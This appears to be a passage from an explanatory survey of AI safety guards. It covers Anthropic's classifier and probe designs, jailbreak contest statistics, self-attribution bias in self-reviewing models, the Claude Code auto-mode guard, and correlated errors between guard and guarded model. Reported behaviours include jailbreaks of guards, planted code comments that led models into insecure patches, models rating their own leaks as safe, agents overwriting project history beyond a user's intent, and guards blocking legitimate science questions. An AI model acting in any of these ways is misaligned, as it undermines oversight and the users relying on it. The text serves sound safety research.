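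Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It assesses the prompt first, then repeatedly reassesses the prompt and answer together as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the team's existing input classifier already did the job well. But the new design increased the computation needed for guarding by 50%, because a larger model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, now had to read the outputs that a small model had read before, as well as the prompts.

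### A cheap first stage

The third version reduced that cost with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. The small one costs about a third as much to run, and it escalates roughly 10% of traffic. If checking one exchange with the large classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost of the cascade is

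1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this compute, so the best way to save more was to use a lighter first stage. In the fourth version, a probe on Claude's activations replaced the small classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute drops to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of the previous figure, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

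Many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage because users never notice them. Out of a million queries, the probe escalates about 55,000, and the system ultimately blocks about 500. If Claude refused every query the probe escalated, it would turn away about one in 18.

Its misses are a bigger problem, because the second stage never sees them. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of violations, and the final decision misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

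m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

If m₁ is 2% and m₂ is 5%, the cascade's miss rate is 6.9%, higher than the 5% the second stage would have if it checked all the traffic. In the previous section, stopping any summary that either model flagged reduced misses. A cascade stops only what both stages flag, so it reduces false alarms and compute instead. The first stage's threshold therefore has to be low. For the third version, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

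### How the probe works

This is the weighted-sum probe from the first section, applied to the activations from every layer of the guarded model. It produces a raw score z for each token, and a positive z means harm is more likely than not. Running a probe like this on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

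Training the probe is harder than its simple design suggests, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes a chemistry lesson and the other gives instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that shared paragraph halfway between harmless and harmful.

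Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Then they weighted each position's share of the training error by how harmful the probe considered it:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Suppose a harmful exchange has 80 positions with an average score of −4 and 20 with a score of +2. The 80 harmless positions get only about 1% of the total weight, so the probe can score them as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives most of the weight to a single confident false alarm, so training lowers its score. This suits a guard that checks an answer as it appears, because one alarm is enough to cut the answer off.

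Both changes helped, and the combination helped most. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier contests, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

When the probe escalates an exchange, its score still counts in the final decision:

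z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Here z is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probe's probability of harm is 0.90 and the classifier's is 0.30, their values of z are 2.20 and −0.85. The weighted sum is 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. Whether the guard stops that exchange depends on the threshold, which Anthropic has not published.

### Less overlap between the scores

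Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of guards, setting each pair's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the harmless conversations in a public collection. The probe and the larger classifier together let the fewest attacks through, far fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

The likely reason is that the two classifiers were too similar. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two equally good guards give harmless exchanges an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 around both. The operator averages the two scores and sets the threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The miss rate then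 depends on how strongly the noise in the two guards correlates:

| Correlation of the noise | Miss rate of the pair |
|---|---|
| 1 (the second guard adds nothing) | 18% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally for scores of this kind. A second guard that makes nearly the same errors as the first adds almost nothing, even if it is accurate.

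The published correlation is weaker evidence than a correlation between the guards' errors would be. It compares how the guards ranked exchanges, and two good guards should rank them similarly because some exchanges are more harmful than others. A noisy guard would also correlate less with every other guard. But noise alone would not make the pair so much better than either guard by itself, so the probe probably picks up something the classifier misses. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. This hardly matters for the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

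The probe learned from the same data as the classifiers, so it is surprising that they differ. Its training labels were the scores of another Constitutional Classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, but its input is activations instead of text. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the redesign, adds that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. That is plausible, but the contests did not test it separately.

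Anthropic fine-tuned all of these guards from Claude models or other internal ones, and a Claude model wrote the original training examples. The guards could therefore share blind spots with the Claude models they guard, as Privacy Filter could with the GPT-5 models. The overlap can't be complete, because in the 2025 tests classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training. Neither paper tested a guard built from another company's models, so it is unknown whether one would have caught more of the remaining 5%.

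### Four versions against paid attackers

Anthropic ran a contest for each of the four versions, including its rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the contest. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious failure if one method got answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. They excluded participants whom the guard had rarely refused, because they might have been using the free access for something else.

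| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures that covered all eight questions | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.87 | 1.00–3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.11–3.20 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.29–2.05 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.81 |

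Participants also reported how long their successful attacks took. The four attacks on the first version that covered all eight questions took 27 hours on average, and the one on the second version took 100 hours. Serious failures in the cascade took 33 hours on average. The single failure in the last version took 30 hours, and all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that version. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest failure took longer in this version than in any other. But the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be faster than a single attack, so this measure favours whichever version has the fewest failures.

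An attack that gets past a guard can also make the model's answers less accurate. The team applied two attacks on the older design to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

### What 21 failures can establish

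The failure rate fell by almost three-quarters between the first version and the last, but the last figure rests on a single failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The exact 95% interval excludes values of the expected count λ for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, is below 2.5%. For one failure, the lower end solves 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and the upper end solves e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 attempts gives the last interval in the table, 0.01 to 2.81 per 100,000. This interval overlaps most of the first version's, which is 1.00 to 3.20.

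Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so comparing them directly is more informative. The first and last versions had 14 failures between them, and the last version received 22% of their combined attempts. If both were equally easy to break, the last version would still have had at most one of the 14 failures about 15% of the time. Its true failure rate could be anything from under 1% of the first version's to 1.8 times as high. Anthropic also states that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but that claim is based on two failures, and equal rates would produce a count that low about 25% of the time.

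Pooling the three versions that read the whole exchange gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that read prompts and answers separately. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference at least this large in favour of the three versions would arise about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate support for judging outputs together with their inputs, but it doesn't show which of the three versions is best.

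The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of security than it sounds. The first version had four failures that covered all eight questions, and the last had none, but this result would occur more than a third of the time even if the two were equally vulnerable. Participants also made 569,000 attempts on the cascade without finding a universal jailbreak, yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the contest found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

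These calculations also treat attempts as independent, but one skilled participant may produce several failures, so the real uncertainty is wider than the intervals. The four versions guarded three different Claude models, and for the last two versions Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Much of this helped the attackers, so the guard may have improved more than the counts indicate.

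A language model also graded the answers. In the 2025 contest, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports had succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the guard. Some of the answers counted as failures of the guard may therefore have been less dangerous than they looked.

One failure in 198,000 attempts is also not a miss rate, because an attempt may produce nothing harmful, while one failure is a method that can let many harmful answers through. Paid attackers did break every version at least once. The effort required can be estimated only roughly, since one failure in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per failure for attackers like those in the contest.

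### Refusals and compute

| Version | Real traffic refused | Cost of guarding, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is large and well supported. Anthropic reports that the last version uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 guard.

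The refusal rate fell by less than Anthropic's announcement implies. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which came from 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rebuilt 2025 design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the last version of the guard on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting the guard act. The figure includes any real violations the guard flagged, so the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower. Nobody can calculate the guard's precision without knowing how many of the flagged queries were violations.

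### The guards on 2026 models

Anthropic has since used the same design to guard against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that, together with the probe, decides whether to block a request. For most users, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of being refused, so false alarms are less disruptive.

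In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours to jailbreak Opus 4.8, which was protected by a nearly identical guard. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on one task and none that was universal. They had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. The exact confidence interval for the rate of universal jailbreaks still extends to 3.7 per 100,000 attempts.

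The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got further in less time. Within hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, their interim results showed that they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not yet to complete long tasks reliably. Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the guard, and then got the guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

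Anthropic expects the guard to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not expect it to be unbreakable. It plans to update the guard quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Security then depends partly on whether Anthropic learns of successful methods, which attackers have a strong reason to keep secret.

An automated attacker compares models better, because the same program can attack each of them. It could try up to 400 times per task and go back a step whenever the guard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 under its standard guard, and 5% with Fable 5. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's guard flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a good deal of work before the guard flagged the run.

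People also disagree about what counts as a break, and at present the guard's developer usually decides which failures are serious. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim. In another case, Anthropic (2026) argued that a reported bypass had only unlocked routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier to block the bypass. The company has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, based on how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would make counts from different tests easier to compare.

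For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. It uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that the guard blocks as a precaution. The rate of false alarms depends heavily on what people ask. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI, in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the guards had blocked. Counting those questions as failures reduced the score to 55.56%. The guards must therefore have blocked more than a third of these questions, all of them legitimate. The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points. The average refusal rate can therefore look negligible even when chemists or biologists find the model hard to use.

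Anthropic reports that it later updated its biology classifier, which now stops many fewer harmless requests than the version used at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's cyber guard blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5's did and resists the automated attacker about as well. Trajectory Labs tested the new guard for about 74 hours with about 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

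## A model that checks its own work

Anthropic's classifiers are separate models, although the company built most of them from versions of Claude. Many products instead use the guarded model itself as the guard. For example, a coding agent writes a patch (a change to a program's source code) and then decides whether it is good enough to merge, or an assistant proposes an action and then rates its risk. The easiest way to set this up is to ask the model a follow-up question in the same conversation, which also takes little extra compute because the provider doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

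*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model is a worse guard when it checks its own work. Models rated an output as more correct or less risky when it appeared in the conversation as their own reply than when the identical output appeared in a user's message. The paper calls this difference self-attribution bias.

### One patch, three positions

The experiment compares three ways of asking for a rating:

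| Format | Where the patch appears | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, with the request for a rating | The rating |
| Previous turn | In the model's earlier reply, before the request for a rating | The rating |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | The patch, then the rating |

The researchers also varied the source of the patch. A developer can insert any text into a conversation as the model's earlier reply, so the researchers could make another model's patch look like the rating model's own. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier.

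The experiment on code correctness used problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. The projects' own tests determined whether each patch worked. In the security experiment, hidden comments in the code were disguised as maintainers' instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a database query open to attack. This experiment included only patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so a good guard should have stopped all of them. Other experiments involved assistants that read email or operate a computer, including one set in a simulated company where the assistant could leak confidential documents.

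### How much the ratings changed

When models rated their own patches, the AUROC for telling failing patches from passing ones fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. An AUROC of 0.89 means that when a failing patch is paired with a passing one, the failing patch gets the better rating 11% of the time, counting ties as half.

To see what this could mean for a guard, suppose that the scores of passing and failing patches follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the miss rate is then

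Φ(1.645 − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

| Format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | Approximate miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1% | 5% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8% | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11% | 46% |

Real ratings on a ten-point scale won't follow these curves exactly, but the conversion shows that a seemingly small drop in AUROC can multiply the number of misses.

The fresh-context AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for models that could not run the tests. A commenter on the researchers' *Self-Attribution Bias* post on the forum LessWrong wondered how informative the ratings were, because most models seemed to score GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. On harder code, the fresh-context AUROC would probably be lower, and the other formats could reduce it by a larger or smaller amount.

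The security tests produced a similar result. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

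Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the model was told "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or nothing about authorship.

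Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to contradict this. They had ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ingredients on a scale from 1 to 7. All ten scored the same sets higher when they were labeled "your own selection" than when they were labeled "another language model", by about 0.4 points on average. But 0.4 points is about 7% of that scale, and half a point on a ten-point scale is 5%. The two studies may have measured effects of similar size, which the first treated as negligible and the second had enough data to detect. Labels may also matter more for taste in stories than for whether code works, but an operator loses nothing by leaving them out.

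### Why wrong answers gain the most

Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose much more for failing patches than for passing ones. This brings the two groups' ratings closer together, so no pass mark can separate them as well as before. If every rating had risen by one point, the operator could have restored the guard's earlier decisions by raising the pass mark by a point. The AUROC would also have stayed the same, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

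The scale probably explains part of this, since a passing patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point, while a failing patch that scores 3 can gain seven.

Consistency may be another reason for this leniency. A model that has just offered a patch as the solution has implicitly endorsed it, and models learn to write replies that fit with what came before. This would distort the rating only when the patch is wrong, because an accurate rating would then contradict the model's previous reply. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act coherently may distort their ratings in this way, but they did not isolate the mechanism. The leniency remained when the researchers removed the hidden reasoning that had led to the patch, so it doesn't seem to require the model to reread its own arguments.

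As with the checklist judge that Zhu tested, an operator could easily overlook this leniency, because it doesn't add false alarms.

### Tests on supplied examples

The usual test, on a fixed set of supplied examples, can overstate how well a model checks its own work. When Khullar and colleagues had the guard rate another model's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and the same-turn format. A developer with these results would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh context and set the threshold accordingly. In use, the guard would rate its own patches and miss far more than the test suggested.

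The paper describes this comparison inconsistently. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the guard, but the caption of the matching plot has GPT-5 rating its own code and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two ratings came from different guards, and the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 might partly reflect a difference between the two models. A larger comparison, in which each model rated its own patches and the other models' patches, provides better evidence. The increases were concentrated where a model rated its own patches.

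Supplied examples do reveal the bias in some settings. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. In the 2026 paper's ranking for supplied essays about ethical dilemmas, three of the ten models became more lenient when an essay appeared as their own and seven became harsher, although the paper's text describes leniency as the more common response. A developer who tests a guard on supplied essays could therefore expect it to be extra strict even though it is lenient in use.

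A better test would use the live system's exact conversation format and outputs that the model has just written. Every change to the guarded model would then require new outputs and new labels.

### What a fresh context removes

A model can pass its own bad output for other reasons too:

| Problem | How to recognise it | Does a fresh context remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | The same output gets a better rating as the model's own reply than in a user's message | Largely |
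| Self-preference | The judge picks its own text over an equally good one, even when nothing says who wrote them | No |
| Missing knowledge | The judge accepts the error wherever it appears and whoever made it | No |

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has recorded a customer's request for a new kettle as a request for a refund. If it approves the record only because it wrote it in its last reply, having it check the record in a fresh context should fix the problem. But if it has learned to read "make this right" as a request for money, it will probably make the same mistake there too.

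*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested self-preference by showing a model two summaries of a news article, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asking which was better. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to favour their own. When two models compare the same pair of summaries and each favours its own, they can't both be right. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and fine-tuning models to recognise their own text strengthened their preference for it. The judges showed this preference without seeing the conversations that had produced the summaries, so giving a judge a fresh context doesn't remove it.

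Later studies suggest that much of what looked like self-preference had other causes. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score when nothing showed which model had made them. But the selections that models scored highly as their own often received high scores from the other judges too. After adjusting for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

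*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating self-preference from missing knowledge by comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. If the two rates are equal, the judge's errors come from difficulty with the question rather than self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, the paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to such difficulty.

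A guard usually judges one output at a time, so self-preference affects it less than a system that picks the best of several models' answers, but missing knowledge affects both. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers and found that judges favoured their own worse answers mainly on items they had trouble solving. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. The result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding, because reasoning can help a judge work out the right answer without making it less lenient towards its earlier reply.

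### How much a fresh context leaves

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the model review them. It found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the original session. It raised fewer false alarms in the fresh session, but the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant. When it reviewed the work a second time in the original session, with its first review visible, it did clearly worse than in the fresh session.

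This doesn't contradict the experiments on patches, because Claude had not made the planted errors. Those errors resemble supplied examples, on which self-attribution bias is usually weak. The study does show how many errors a model can miss when it reviews in a fresh context, although the automatic matching by line number and keyword may have failed to count some correct findings. Song also excluded one set of reviews after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results, and could not fully verify the remaining records.

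A different model found some of the errors that self-review missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reports that one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 43%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

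The benefit of self-review also depends on how much checking the model has already done. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own draft helped OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had spent 86 seconds on each task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and the paper suggests that it had already caught most of the errors a review could find.

### Judges from the same family

If a model's leniency came from recognising a familiar style or sharing its makers' habits, it might extend to other models from the same company, even in a fresh context. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) provides a test of this. In its benchmark, VCoT-Bench, models fill in missing steps in proofs that programs are correct. A correct step can be written in many ways, so Xie and Wang needed an LLM judge to compare each answer with the reference.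 They tested eight judges on answers to 100 tasks, after agreeing on the correct verdicts between themselves. The miss rate below is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Miss rate, own family | Miss rate, other families |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
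| GPT-5 Mini | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 10.3% |

Four judges were more lenient towards their own family, and three were stricter. Most families supplied only 200 answers, of which only the wrong ones count here, so gaps of one to three points, including DeepSeek V3.2's, could easily be chance. The large gaps are less likely to be chance, and they include both leniency and strictness. GPT-5.2 accepted no wrong answers from any family, but it agreed with the researchers' verdicts only 83% of the time, so it must have rejected many correct ones.

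The other-family group also includes answers from small models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot, and this could make a judge look biased when it isn't. Comparing the two Gemini judges avoids this problem because both judged the same own-family answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 17.5% of the wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 3.5%, so a judge's family evidently doesn't determine how lenient it will be.

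Other research has found that judges prefer answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites one study that found this preference after adjusting for answer quality and another that found it when judges scored answers against a rubric. An operator can't assume that a particular judge will be lenient or strict towards its own family.

### Claude as a guard on Claude

Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, recommends separating review from writing by using a reviewer in a fresh context that sees only the changes and the criteria. The guide also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

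Anthropic uses a similar separation in a live guard, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The guard, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether the agent may run a command. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The engineers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the guard into a bad decision. When they put both kinds of text back, the guard did worse on their test of commands that went beyond what the user had asked for.

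The guard stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real commands that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history. The guard's fresh context left out the agent's justifications, but the guard still had to interpret what the user meant.

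In August 2026, Anthropic made this guard the default on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each reviewed an agent's requests, including one planted dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the guard stopped 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but Claude Code's real users also approve 97% of requests.

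Anthropic chose the planted commands to be clearly dangerous, but when Claude itself goes too far, its actions often look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted. The earlier miss rate of 17% is therefore probably a better guide to how much gets through than the 11% in this test, although Anthropic has since strengthened the guard.

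## Two models that accept the same false claim

If a model is a poor judge of its own work, another model can check it instead, preferably one from a different developer. How well this works depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If both would accept the same false claim, the guard lets it through.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Engineers relied on a similar idea long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. With only two versions, the system compares their outputs. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two such programs, and a large enough difference between their outputs disconnected the system. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a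 million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, worked from the same specification. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

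Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Having programmers at different universities offered little protection against shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program also failed on all of them. Comparing the two programs' outputs would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures unless their wrong outputs happened to differ.

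The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that testing removes one-off slips but leaves misconceptions that many people share.

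Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years after the original, with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Failures coincided on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

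Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 pairs of faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs written by the same agent system and 55% of pairs written by different systems. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

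Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. However, a single bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 programs averaged 173. Any one of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex in the same collection would have been a better remedy, because they never failed and so would have exposed every failure of the others.

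### How often both are wrong

The overlap depends on three numbers. Let E₁ be 1 when the guarded model is wrong on an item and 0 when it is right, and let E₂ do the same for the guard. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate J. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

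covariance = J − p₁p₂

Their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which for variables that are only ever 0 or 1 are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the overlap due to correlation. J is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two models can't share more errors than the better one makes. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, though this matters only when the error rates add up to more than 100%.

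Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and a guard is wrong on 5%. The guard works out its own answer and stops any output that differs from it. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so whenever both are wrong, their answers match and the guard lets the error through.

| Error correlation | Errors that get through, share of all items | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
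| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% | 3.1% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% | 2.4% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.26 between the guard's errors and the model's more than quadruples the miss rate. It also reduces false alarms, because more of the guard's mistakes fall on items where the model is wrong too. An operator who judged guards by complaints about wrongly stopped outputs would therefore prefer a guard that shares more of the model's errors.

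Real guards seem to have correlations of this size. In Atasoy and colleagues' review of news summaries, the misses by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from different developers, have a correlation of ρ = 0.31. This is a rough estimate because the models shared only five misses.

Dividing J by p₁ gives the miss rate directly:

miss rate = p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁)

The miss rate rises as p₁ falls, so a guard can get worse because the model it guards has improved. If the model in the example were wrong on only 2% of items and ρ stayed at 0.26, the guard's miss rate would rise from 22% to 45%. Errors would get through on fewer items, 0.9% instead of 2.2%, but only because the model made fewer errors.

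### Fifteen models judge the same claims

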